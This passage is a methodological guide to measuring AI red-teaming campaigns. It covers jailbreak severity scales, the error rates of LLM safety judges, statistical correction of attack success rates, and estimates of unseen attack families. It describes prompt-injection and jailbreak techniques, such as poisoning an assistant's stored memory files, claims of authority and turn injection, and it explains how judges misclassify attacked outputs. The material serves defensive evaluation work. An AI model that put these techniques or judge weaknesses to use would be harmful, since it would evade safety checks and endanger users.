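A yes-or-no verdict is easy to count, but it depends on a cutoff. Humans labeled each reply in Mu's first set as failed, partially successful or successful. Mu counted partial successes as successes, and counting them as failures would have lowered the attack success rate for the same replies. A yes-or-no verdict also gives a vague hint and a complete working attack the same weight.

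In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak for cyberattacks is. The company was developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, according to Quartz (2026). The scale runs from 0 ("informational") to 4 ("critical"), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating combines scores on four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
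- *Breadth* is how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores determines a provisional level. Reviewers can raise this level, for instance if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is level 0 and isn't rated further.

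Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have received a high rating. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, so a severity rating needs a date and a description of the tools used for comparison.

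Most of this scale applies to a technique, not to a single attempt. A judge that reads one reply can help estimate the capability gain, but measuring breadth requires running the technique on many goals, and discoverability depends on what is already public. Testers can therefore use a yes-or-no judge for every attempt and reserve severity ratings for the techniques that succeed. They should then report how many techniques reached each level, since an average would be misleading when one level-4 jailbreak may be far worse than several at level 1. The scale is only a draft and doesn't cover prompt injection or harms outside cybersecurity.

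### How judges perform on attacked outputs

Developers often validate a judge on ordinary replies, where most refusals and most harmful answers are obvious, but attacks produce stranger text. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 preprint, tested how accurately judges score such text. The researchers ran five attack methods, including PAIR and GCG, on four open models, using 100 harmful requests. A version of StrongReject screened the outputs, and people labelled 6,642 outputs that it had marked as harmful. They rated the model's compliance, even if its information was wrong, from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and counted 3 or more as harmful.

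According to the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of these outputs harmful and 5,205 harmless. About 78% of the screening judge's reported successes were therefore false, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs.

The researchers next compared the human labels with four other judges, including Llama Guard 3 and a classifier from HarmBench. On a balanced set of 2,746 outputs, where random guessing would be right half the time, the judges did only slightly better on average. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's replies. Moving the cutoff did not solve the problem. One judge scored between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, on a measure where 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect separation.

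These results look inconsistent with Mu's, where the HarmBench classifier was right on 88.3% of replies, but much of the difference probably comes from which replies the researchers chose. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used labels only for outputs that StrongReject had already marked as harmful, so the sample included StrongReject's false positives and left out nearly all the easy refusals. The study is therefore poor evidence about accuracy over a whole campaign, and it can't show how many successes the judges missed. It is much better evidence that a second automated judge is a poor way to check the first one's reported successes.

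#### Agreement between judges

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. To measure how far a panel agreed, the researchers calculated a concordance score for each output,

*S* = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of judges that call the output harmful. The score is 1 if the judges are unanimous, 0 if they split evenly, and about 0.19 if three of four agree. For several of the 100 requests, the judges were almost unanimous and still usually wrong. The researchers also looked at outputs on which all the other judges had made a mistake. One judge, which was right 54% of the time overall, was right on only 17% of these. If the judges' errors had been independent, its accuracy would have stayed near 54%. A majority vote cannot correct an error that most of the judges share.

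#### Effects on attack success rates

The researchers corrected each attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's *precision*, the share of reported successes that people confirmed. In one comparison, the Best-of-N attack had the highest reported rate but the lowest corrected rate. Best-of-N submits many slightly altered versions of a request, up to 10,000 in this study, and counts the goal as achieved if the judge marks any reply as harmful. Each extra try gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If the judge's errors are independent and its false-positive rate is 1%, the chance of at least one false success is 22% after 25 attempts and 63% after 100. The paper recommends collecting several reported successes for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

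Judges can also miss real successes, which matters most when a score depends on a threshold. Timm and colleagues, for example, count an attack as universal only if its success rate is above 75%. If a judge missed 20% of real successes and never mistook a failure for a success, an attack would need a true success rate of about 94% to count as universal.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* uses the panel of judges that had the best balance of errors among those its developers tested. The panel missed 16.4% of hazardous replies and marked 37.9% of safe ones as hazardous, so a target that never gave a hazardous reply could still get an unsafe-response rate of about 38%. The developers therefore warn readers not to treat the absolute rates as precise, and they grade each system against a fixed reference instead.

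#### Eight judges under the same attacks

In an October 2026 study, Li and colleagues gave eight judges the same attacks on four tasks, such as screening requests and detecting phishing emails. The judge that best resisted manipulation on one task was not the best on another, so testers need to validate a judge on the task they will use it for.

The judges also differed without any attack. The six in the request-screening test caught 79% to 89% of harmful requests and wrongly stopped 9% to 27% of harmless ones. The general-purpose language models changed their decision roughly 2% to 9% of the time when given the same input again. A small difference between two campaigns may therefore come from the judge, and testers can measure how often the judge changes its decision by having it judge some replies twice.

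### Correcting the attack success rate

If testers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can estimate the true success rate from the observed one. Let *r* be the true rate and *o* the observed rate. The *detection rate* *d* is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and the *false-positive rate* *f* is the share of failures that it marks as successes. The observed rate then has two parts, the real successes that the judge detects and the failures that it gets wrong:

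*o* = *r* × *d* + (1 − *r*) × *f*

Subtracting *f* from both sides gives *o* − *f* = *r* × (*d* − *f*), so

*r* = (*o* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it for language-model judges.

In the example test with 200 goals, the judge marked 65 of 5,000 attempts as successes, a rate of 1.3%. Suppose earlier validation gave a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 85%. The corrected rate is

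(1.3% − 1%) / (85% − 1%) ≈ 0.36%

This corresponds to about 18 real successes in 5,000 attempts. The judge would have detected about 15 of them, so about 50 of the 65 reported successes are false.

Multiplying the observed rate by precision, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, gives 0.30% here, which is too low because it leaves out the successes the judge missed. Precision also changes with the true success rate. The judge's precision is about 23% in this test but would be 96% in a test where a fifth of the attempts succeeded. Evaluators therefore can't apply the precision from a validation set full of successful attacks to a campaign where success is rare, but they can apply the detection and false-positive rates, provided the judge treats real successes and real failures the same way in both sets.

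#### Uncertainty in the corrected rate

The corrected rate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate when the false-positive rate is close to the observed success rate. With a false-positive rate of 0.5% instead of 1%, the corrected rate would be 0.95%, or about 47 successes. With a false-positive rate of 1.5%, it would be −0.24%, which is impossible.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to systems that recommend products and films. For the film collection, the researchers had only three labelled examples for estimating one of the error rates, and three of the four corrected figures were below zero.

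Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance, which measures the uncertainty in the corrected rate:

Var(*r*) ≈ [ *o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *r*² *d*(1 − *d*)/*m*₁ ] / (*d* − *f*)²

Here *n* is the number of attempts in the test, *m*₀ is the number of human-labelled failures in the validation set, and *m*₁ is the number of human-labelled successes. With 500 labelled failures and 100 labelled successes, the standard error in the example is about 0.56 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate of 0.36%. Nearly nine-tenths of the variance comes from the false-positive rate. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labelling work, the validation set would have about 20 labelled failures for every labelled success.

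Human labels are sometimes more useful for estimating the success rate directly than for correcting the judge. If people instead labelled 600 attempts chosen at random from the test and ignored the judge, the standard error would be about 0.24 percentage points, less than half that of the corrected estimate. Lee and colleagues likewise found that direct human evaluation had lower variance than any of their seven corrected judges on a public comparison of chatbots. The correction is more useful when successes are common and the judge is accurate.

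### Checking reported successes by hand

With only 65 reported successes, testers can read them all and remove the false ones without estimating the false-positive rate. The checkers should not see the judge's verdict or reasons, because these can influence them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges this problem in its own labelling, where the form displayed the judge's verdict. Mixing in some attempts that the judge did not mark as successes also helps, because otherwise the checkers know its verdict on every attempt they read.

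Suppose the check confirms 15 successes, in 6 goals. Five of them come from five of the 15 goals with one reported success each. The other ten all come from one of the five goals with ten reported successes each. In the other four of those goals, every reported success was false. The judge might, for example, have marked a reply as a success whenever it described a scam in order to warn about it.

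| Score | Judge's verdicts | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | 65 / 5,000 = 1.3% | 15 / 5,000 = 0.3% |
| Share of goals broken in 25 attempts | 20 / 200 = 10% | 6 / 200 = 3% |

The formula predicted the first corrected score fairly well, but it could not have predicted the second, because it does not identify which goals the attacker broke. Four goals account for 40 of the 50 false successes. The judge's verdicts already contained a hint of this clustering, since the judge reported successes in only 20 goals, whereas 50 false successes spread at random across 200 goals would have affected about 44. Collecting several reported successes per goal would not have exposed these errors, because each of the four goals had ten.

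#### Looking for missed successes

The judge marked the other 4,935 attempts as failures, but some may have succeeded. Testers can rarely read them all, so they check a random sample. Suppose they read 300 and find no successes. If 1% of the 4,935 had succeeded, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 1% of these attempts, or about 49, succeeded.

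Adding these to the 15 confirmed successes gives a possible total of 15 to 64, or a true rate between 0.3% and about 1.3%. The judge's 85% detection rate suggests that it missed only about three successes, but that rate comes from earlier material and this sample is too small to confirm it. *Defense-as-Skill* similarly checked equal numbers of reported successes and failures, found no missed successes, and warned that this did not mean the true number was zero.

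Choosing the sample better can narrow the range. If 4,000 of the unmarked attempts were short, standard refusals, testers could check a few of those and concentrate on the remaining 935. Finding no missed successes in 300 of those 935 would limit the number missed in that group to fewer than ten. The refusals still need checking because a reply can begin with a refusal and then help with the request.

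### When the correction breaks

The formula uses one false-positive rate for the whole test, but judges can make far more mistakes on some goals than on others. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of repeated attacks on small open models, fitted a false-positive rate of about 0.3% across all prompts for one pair of judge and target. On the 20 prompts on which the target was strongest, the judge reported about 1.4% of the replies as successes, and almost all of those were false. Correcting the scores on those prompts with the 0.3% rate would have left most of the false successes in place.

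Clustered errors also make a validation set less informative than its size suggests, because a hundred labelled replies to one goal may all repeat the same mistake. Testers should label replies to many different goals and calculate the uncertainty by goal. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to compare reviews of scientific papers, handled a similar problem by resampling whole papers instead of individual comparisons. The researchers say they had to assume, without testing, that the judge's error rates were the same for human reviews as for the AI reviews in their validation set.

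If most of the replies used to validate a judge are plain refusals, its false-positive rate will look low because refusals are easy to recognise. Mu's second set of 330 replies contained no refusals, and people had labelled 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. The JailbreakBench judge was right on 85.5% of these replies, but a judge that labelled every reply a failure would have been right on 78%. More than a third of the successes reported by the JailbreakBench judge were false. Even JADES, the best of the six judges, had a false-positive rate of 3.9% on this set. If only 10 of 1,000 such replies were real successes, JADES would report about 39 false ones.

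The judge's error rates can also change with the target. Suppose a new version of a model gives longer, more detailed warnings, and the judge's false-positive rate rises from 1% to 2%. If the true success rate is still 0.36%, the observed rate will be about 2.3%. Correcting it with the old false-positive rate gives 1.5%, so the new version will appear about four times as vulnerable as the old one.

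*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an error of this kind large enough to reverse a comparison. The study compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers. On biology questions, *d* − *f* for one judge was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, where 1 would be a perfect judge and 0 a useless one. A comparison that used the same error rates for both models confidently identified the wrong model as more accurate. A small *d* − *f* makes this worse because the formula divides by it, which magnifies any mismatch in the error rates.

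Fiedler recommends estimating *d* − *f* separately for each model and reporting it with a confidence interval. For a safety test, this means labelling some replies from every target, and preferably from every attack family, before applying the correction. If the error rates differ clearly between two targets, each needs its own correction. If *d* − *f* is close to zero for either target, the judge is too weak for any correction to work, and people will have to label the replies directly.

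## Measuring coverage and estimating what was missed

Even with a perfect judge, a campaign only provides results for the attacks that were tried. Suppose a longer campaign against the email assistant ends with 120 confirmed successes, and the testers sort them into 18 attack families, each based on one technique, such as pretending to come from the user's employer. The developer can try to fix these 18 weaknesses, but also wants to know how many others the attacker missed.

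### Three meanings of coverage

Coverage is a share of some total, and people use the word for shares of three different totals.

| Total | What coverage measures | Do testers know the total? |
|---|---|---|
| Cells of a taxonomy | How much of a planned grid, such as risks by strategies, the campaign reached | Yes, because they chose the grid |
| Techniques | How many of the listed ways of building an attack the campaign tried or made work | Yes, but only for techniques on the list |
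| All attacks that would work | How much of what could break the target the campaign has found | No, they can only estimate it |

Reports that measure coverage with a grid or a list of techniques also differ in whether they count an entry once the attacker has tried it or only once an attempt has succeeded. Against a robust target, a thorough campaign should try nearly every entry and succeed with very few. A low success share alone could mean that the target resisted or that the attacker barely tried, so a report should give both the share of entries tried and the share that succeeded.

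The number of findings is a poor measure of coverage. Wei and colleagues required their search of GPT-OSS-20B to reach most of six threat categories, and it found 47 weaknesses across all six. When they dropped this requirement, the search still found 44 weaknesses, but in only two categories. Dropping a separate requirement for varied attacks reduced the total to 39, in four categories.

### Filling a grid of risks and strategies

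*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage of a grid. Its program tests personal assistants such as OpenClaw, which keep files of instructions, memories and installed skills and reload them in later sessions. If an attacker uses an email or web page to get a malicious instruction into one of these files, the instruction can affect the assistant long after the email or page has gone. In the "inject" setting, the program tests whether outside material can make the assistant add malicious content to its own files. In the "trigger" setting, the files already contain malicious content, and the program tests whether it leads the assistant to do something harmful.

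AutoRedClaw's grid combines nine risks, such as credential theft, with twelve attack strategies, such as overriding the assistant's instructions, for a total of 108 combinations. Without guidance, the model that writes the attacks tends to reuse a few of them. AutoRedClaw therefore counts the samples collected for each combination and keeps a summary of recurring phrasings and scenarios. It instructs the model to favour combinations with few samples and to avoid the patterns in the summary.

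Within the first 500 successful samples, the program reached more than 95 of the 108 cells (about 88%) in the trigger setting and more than 65 (about 60%) in the inject setting. Inject attacks are harder, and after 1,500 generated samples, 20.1% of them had worked, compared with 46.1% of trigger attacks. Some of the empty inject cells may therefore be combinations the assistant resists, while others may only have needed more attempts.

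Coverage was still increasing when the program passed 500 successes, so the grid was not yet exhausted. A flat curve would have been harder to interpret, because it can mean either that the remaining cells contain no working attack or that the attacker can no longer generate new kinds of attack, as may have happened in Mitra's archive search.

The percentage also depends on how finely the testers divide the grid. AutoRedClaw sorts its attacks by risk, strategy, setting and which of five kinds of file they involve. Combining all four features would give 1,080 cells, and 500 successes would fill fewer than half of them even if each fell in a different cell. A cell counts as covered after one success, so even a full grid doesn't show how thoroughly the testers searched each cell.

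### Technique coverage beside the attack success rate

A cell in AutoRedClaw's grid depends partly on the harm the attacker wants. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) instead classifies prompt injections only by how the attacker constructs the text. It uses a taxonomy called PIATLAS, which divides six broad classes, including social engineering and obfuscation, into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Technique coverage is the share of the 34 techniques with at least one successful injection.

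They argue for reporting this share beside the attack success rate because an attacker needs only one technique that works. Let *R*(*c*) be the share of scenarios that the target survives against the best attacker restricted to class *c*. The target is only as robust as its lowest *R*(*c*). If the testers try only some of the classes, the lowest value they see is at least as high as the lowest over all classes, so leaving out a class can make the target look safer than it is, but never less safe.

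An adaptive attacker can still miss attacks that work. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash survived 60% of scenarios against a general adaptive attacker with 150 attempts, but only 36% when the attacker had to use a technique called turn injection. The general attacker could also have used turn injection but did not make full use of it.

In each scenario, Damianakis and Psounis's attack program, AutoPI, uses a language model to write one injection for every sub-technique in the taxonomy, and then to rewrite the ones that fail using a judge's diagnosis of what went wrong. The program can also skip the taxonomy and refine one strong attack. They compared both versions with existing attackers on AgentDojo, a public set of tasks for AI agents, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target.

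| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 | 78 |
| AutoPI, refining one attack | 68.2% | 20 | 35 |
| PIMiner, which reuses a library of strategies | 57.3% | 22 | 48 |
| Climbing the Hill, trained by reinforcement learning | 84.1% | 21 | 38 |

The success rates come from runs with roughly the same computing budget. The coverage figures for PIMiner and Climbing the Hill come from longer runs, which should favour them. Even so, Climbing the Hill used only two-thirds as many techniques as the full version of AutoPI, though it broke about twice as many scenarios. Trained attackers often narrow their range of techniques in this way, and more than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successful injections included a claim of authority.

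Coverage matters when developers use the attacks to train the target. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which researchers added attacks based mostly on two templates to a model's training. An unfamiliar attack family then succeeded against that model 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

#### How much of AutoPI's lead is real

An attacker with more successes has more chances to include a rare technique, so comparisons of coverage should use equal numbers of successes. With 98 successes each, AutoPI's full version averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. This reduces AutoPI's lead over PIMiner from nine techniques to 2.5, so much of its advantage appears only in a long campaign.

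On IPI Arena, a benchmark with only 41 scenarios, the order reversed. At equal numbers of successes, PIMiner showed 16.9 techniques, Climbing the Hill 13.5 and AutoPI 8.8. Damianakis and Psounis attribute this to the number of techniques per injection, about five for PIMiner and under two for AutoPI. In a small sample, an attacker that puts several techniques into every message gets a high score even if it sends nearly the same message each time.

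The results for Claude Haiku 5.5, the most robust target tested, are also weak evidence, because each attacker broke only four to six of 97 scenarios. The paper's headline figure of 25% to 400% higher coverage comes from AutoPI succeeding in five of the six classes, while the other adaptive attackers succeeded in one to four.

The scoring may also be circular, because AutoPI writes its attacks from the same list of techniques that the researchers use to score them. The researchers reduced this risk by labelling every attacker's successes from the text alone, without using the technique the attacker intended. But an attacker that invented a technique outside the list would still get no credit for it.

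### Deciding whether an attack is new

A claim that an attack is novel needs a stated reference set for comparison. Wei and colleagues describe 12 of their 47 findings as novel compared with their starting prompts, patterns in public benchmarks and known attack families. A company with a large private collection of attacks might recognise some of the 12. The reference set also needs a date, because an attack that was new in January may be in public collections by June.

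Many researchers measure an attack's novelty by comparing its *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, with those of the other attacks. The attack counts as new if its embedding is far from all the others. This takes little computation and removes near-copies, but the distance between two texts doesn't reliably show whether they use different techniques.

A search that rewards distance between embeddings can favour new wording over new techniques. Suppose one planted email claims to come from the IT department and asks in formal English for test-file.txt. A second claims to come from the finance director and asks in chatty French for a calendar entry to be deleted. Both rely on a false claim of authority, but their embeddings may be far apart, so the search would favour the second email. A third email copies most of the first one's wording but presents the request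 as software output. This is a different technique, but the search might discard it because the text is similar.

Damianakis and Psounis removed one source of error by replacing each attack's goal with a placeholder before calculating its embedding. The choice of embedding model still affected which attacker's attacks ranked as more varied. Over all the scenarios that the attackers broke, PIMiner's attacks were about as varied as AutoPI's with one model and more varied with another. On scenarios that the benchmark's stock attack could not break, AutoPI's attacks were more varied with both models. Damianakis and Psounis also cite earlier work showing that surface edits can inflate embedding-based measures of variety.

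Comparing technique labels avoids some of these errors. The *Jaccard distance* between two attacks is the share of their combined techniques that only one of them uses. If one attack uses authority and urgency and another uses authority and translation, they share one of three techniques, so the distance is 2/3. The average distance between successful attacks was 0.75 for AutoPI, 0.60 for PIMiner and 0.33 for Climbing the Hill. This measure is also biased, because attacks with fewer labels tend to overlap less, and AutoPI's attacks had fewer labels.

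A reasonable procedure is to group near-copies using embeddings and then have people label one or two attacks from each group. The labellers should describe how each attack works without mentioning its wording or goal. If the description fits a family in the reference set, the attack is a variation on that family, even if its text is unusual.

### Techniques outside the taxonomy

AutoPI's full version and its three rivals together succeeded with all 34 techniques. Twenty-five worked for both AutoPI and at least one rival, six only for AutoPI and three only for rivals. This is 100% coverage of the listed techniques, but it provides no evidence about techniques missing from the list, because there was no category in which to record a success with one.

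Some of the gaps are deliberate. AutoPI does not run the optimisation programs that find strings meaningless to people, does not alter images or audio, and leaves the choice of where to plant the text to the benchmark. It also tries one sub-technique at a time, whereas the typical human-written template combines three techniques. The 132 sub-techniques can form 8,646 pairs, and a campaign that succeeds with every sub-technique separately may have tested very few of these.

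Coverage gaps also appear when products change. Li, Hu and colleagues report that attacks from two older benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, succeeded at most 1% of the time against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their own inject cases, which target an assistant's stored files, succeeded 64.7% and 62.0% of the time. The comparison favours the newer benchmark because AutoRedClaw kept only cases in which the attack had already worked on an OpenClaw assistant running another model. The difference is still large, and running every test in the older benchmarks would have left the stored files untested.

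### Good–Turing and the next new family

A complete list of techniques is not necessary for estimating what a campaign missed. Some information about the families that have not appeared is in the ones that have appeared only once or twice. Suppose the sizes of the 18 families in the email assistant campaign are as follows:

- 6 families have one success each.
- 3 families have two successes each.
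- 9 families share the other 108 successes.

Now suppose that the testers pick one of the 120 successes at random and set it aside. The chance that its family does not appear among the other 119 is 6/120, because this happens only if they picked one of the six single successes. Setting one success aside is much like waiting for the next one. The chance that the next success will belong to a new family is therefore about

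*U* = *f*₁ / *n* = 6 / 120 = 5%

where *f*₁ is the number of families seen once and *n* is the number of successes. I. J. Good published this estimator in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, and statisticians call it Good–Turing.

The derivation assumes only that the successes are independent draws with fixed shares. It needs no assumption about how many families exist or how common each one is. If family *i* accounts for a share *pᵢ* of this attacker's successes, the expected number of families seen once in *n* draws is the sum of *n* *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹ over all families. Dividing by *n* gives the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is exactly the expected share of successes that belong to families not seen in *n* − 1 draws.

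The 5% estimate is imprecise because it is based on only six single successes. The usual approximation for its standard error is √(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂ − *f*₁²/*n*) / *n*, where *f*₂ is the number of families seen twice. This gives 2.9 percentage points, so a 95% interval would extend from zero to about 11%.

The 5% is the chance per success, not per attempt. On average, the testers would need about 20 more successes to find a new family. If the campaign took 5,000 attempts to produce 120 successes, the chance per attempt is 6/5,000, or 0.12%, and those 20 successes would take about 830 attempts.

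### Chao1 and the number of families

Good–Turing estimates how often new families will turn up, not how many there are. The *Chao1* estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives a lower bound on the number. If many families have appeared once and few have appeared twice, most of the rare families have probably not appeared at all. The formula is

total families ≥ *S* + ((*n* − 1) / *n*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

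where *S* is the number of families seen so far. In the example, this gives 18 + (119/120) × 36/6 ≈ 24, so the attacker has probably missed at least six families.

The bound comes from comparing the expected numbers of families seen zero times, once and twice, which are the sums over all families of (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ, *n* *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹ and ½*n*(*n* − 1)*pᵢ*²(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the middle sum is at most 2*n*/(*n* − 1) times the product of the other two. Rearranging this gives a minimum for the expected number of families seen zero times. The expected number equals this minimum only if all the families are equally common. If some are much rarer than others, more families remain unseen than the minimum indicates.

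About 95% of the successes this attacker would produce now belong to known families, but the testers know only 18 of at least 24 families, or at most about 75%. The 95% figure is more relevant to the risk from many attackers who behave like this one. The missing families matter more to a developer worried about a single determined attacker, who may start with a technique that the one in this campaign rarely uses.

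Both estimates depend on how the testers define a family. If they decide that two of the single successes are variations of one technique, there are 17 families, four seen once and four seen twice. The chance of a new family then falls to 3.3%, and the estimated minimum number of families falls from 24 to 19. False successes can raise both estimates if they tend to be odd, isolated replies that look like separate families. Testers should therefore count only successes that people have confirmed and sort them into families by a written rule.

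### The same idea in software testing

Ecologists use these methods to estimate how many species a survey has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied them to fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs for other software and looks for ones that make it crash. Each input corresponds to an animal caught in the survey. The input's species is the path the software takes through its code on that input, together with whether it crashes.

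Böhme ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on an image-processing library for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found 4,944 paths, of which 447 had appeared only once and 70 twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would find a new path was 447/63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million, and the expected wait for a new path had grown from about a minute and a half to 15 minutes. AFL displays the time since the last new path, but Böhme found that a rate based on this time could change by a factor of up to 10,000 within seconds.

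The fuzzer found no crash in this campaign, but Good–Turing still gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose an error (*Assurances in Software Testing*, 2018). An input that causes the first crash would belong to a new species, so a crash can't be more likely than finding a new species.

This bound is harder to apply to a language model because replies have no natural equivalent of a path. If testers sort replies into a few broad kinds, such as refusals and warnings, every kind will appear many times and the estimated chance of a success will be zero, regardless of the target's weaknesses. If they count every differently worded reply as its own kind, the estimate will be close to 100%.

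Böhme's estimates also apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. Red teaming has the same limit. If an attacker writes only in English, counting its attacks provides no evidence about attacks in Thai.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

Good–Turing and Chao1 assume that successes are independent and that each family's share stays the same. Most attackers that testers use break both assumptions because they learn from earlier attempts.

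Suppose the attacker in the email example rewrites each of its successes once, and each rewritten version also succeeds. Every family now has at least two successes, so *f*₁ is zero. The estimated chance of finding a new family is therefore zero, and Chao1 gives a total of 18. The estimates no longer show any missing families, although the attacker has learned nothing about them.

Other attackers create the opposite bias. AutoRedClaw steers towards combinations with few samples, so it may move on from a family after one success even if the family isn't rare. That raises *f*₁ and makes the unseen part look larger. An attacker can also suddenly become more capable. In Böhme's campaign, AFL had reached 70.5% of the library's program statements after ten minutes. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but AFL found a productive new area and reached 83.3%.

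Chao1's lower bound can fail too. Based on Böhme's figures, the estimated total after 12 hours was about 6,370 paths, well above the estimate of 5,408 at the end of the week. The estimate after 24 hours was about 5,200, fewer than the 5,392 paths AFL had found by the end of the week.

Böhme nevertheless found that the estimates were reasonably accurate on six programs, in campaigns totaling 8.2 months, and that they improved as the campaigns got longer. Their accuracy is still an open question, and *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes further tests of how well such methods estimate the maximum coverage a fuzzer can reach. The fuzzing results also give only limited reassurance for red teaming, where a campaign may have a few hundred successes instead of tens of millions of inputs.

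Testers can reduce the bias by running many separate sessions that start from the same point and do not share findings. The attacker can adapt freely within a session. The testers then count the sessions in which each family appears, not the number of successes. Böhme's article includes a version of the model for inputs that belong to several species, which suits sessions that produce several families. If 30 sessions produce six families that each appear in only one session, the next session should produce about 6/30, or 0.2, new families on average. This estimate still doesn't account for families that no such session would produce.

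### Comparing two searches with capture–recapture

Another way to estimate the unseen uses two searches of the same target. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and later make a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about a fifth of the fish in the lake. For two searches that find *a* and *b* families, with *m* in common, the estimated total is

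*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*

Anthropic's comparison of Anvil with human testers on biological weapons provides suitable numbers. According to 智东西, researchers sampled records from both sides, and Claude summarised the attack methods and grouped them into 54 strategy clusters. Both sides used 30 of the clusters, only the humans used 18, and only Anvil used 6.

People therefore used 48 strategies and Anvil used 36. Anvil's 36 included 30 of the people's 48, or 62.5%. If it also found 62.5% of all strategies, the estimated total is 48 × 36 / 30 ≈ 58. The two sets of records together contain 54 strategies, so about four would be missing from both.

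Anvil's attacks were generally more severe than people's but covered fewer strategies. Its average score was higher on 21 of the 30 shared strategies, and the median score of its six unique strategies was 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 that only people found. But a developer who relied on Anvil alone would have missed a third of the 54 known strategies, compared with a ninth for one who relied on people alone. People's wider range is not surprising, since Anthropic says its bug bounty has had hundreds of participants, while all of Anvil's sessions use versions of one model.

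#### Why 58 is probably too low

The formula assumes that Anvil is equally likely to find a strategy whether or not people find it. But some strategies are easy to find, so both people and Anvil will find them. This increases the overlap, which makes each search look more complete than it is.

The effect can be large. Suppose that 27 of the 30 shared strategies are so easy that both sides are certain to find them, and the other three come from a harder group in which people found 21 strategies and Anvil found 9. The formula then gives 21 × 9 / 3 = 63 hard strategies, or 90 strategies in total. The observed counts are the same as before, but the estimated number of missed strategies rises from about four to 36.

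Some of Anvil's opening strategies, such as splitting a request over several messages or using a foreign language, may also have come from earlier human attacks. If so, the two searches shared some ideas from the start, which would increase the overlap further.

The way Anthropic counted strategies adds to the uncertainty. A strategy that appeared in only a few sessions could easily be missing from the sampled records, which leaves common strategies overrepresented. Claude also grouped the strategies into clusters. If it put unfamiliar human methods in the same clusters as ones it recognised, the overlap would be too high and the total too low. Clusters that were too narrow could have the opposite effect. Testers should therefore repeat the grouping with people or another model and check how much the total changes.

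For these reasons, 58 is best treated as a rough minimum. It also covers only strategies that people or Anvil used against one kind of safeguard, and these would not necessarily produce a severe jailbreak.

AutoPI's results can be used to check the formula because the total is known. Its full version succeeded with 31 techniques and its rivals with 28, and 25 of these were the same, so the formula gives 31 × 28 / 25 ≈ 35. The correct total is 34, because the taxonomy has 34 techniques and each worked for at least one attacker. This was an easy test because each side had already found more than 80% of the techniques. The formula can be less accurate when both searches have missed a lot.

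### Uses on language models so far

Few researchers have applied these estimators to language models, and the clearest examples do not involve attacks. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses Good–Turing to help estimate how many distinct meanings a model's answers to one question could have. A small sample of answers will usually miss some of them and make the model look more certain than it is. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities: How Many Theorems Do LLMs Know?* (2025) concerns a similar problem about knowledge and draws on research into unseen species.

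*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) is closer to safety testing. It proposes that, within one field of use, the number of known kinds of failure grows only logarithmically with the number of failures examined. If so, going from 100 failures to 1,000 would reveal about as many new kinds as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The paper presents this as a postulate. Existing lists of errors give only the number of kinds found by the end of a study, but testing the postulate requires counting how many appear in smaller samples of the same failures.

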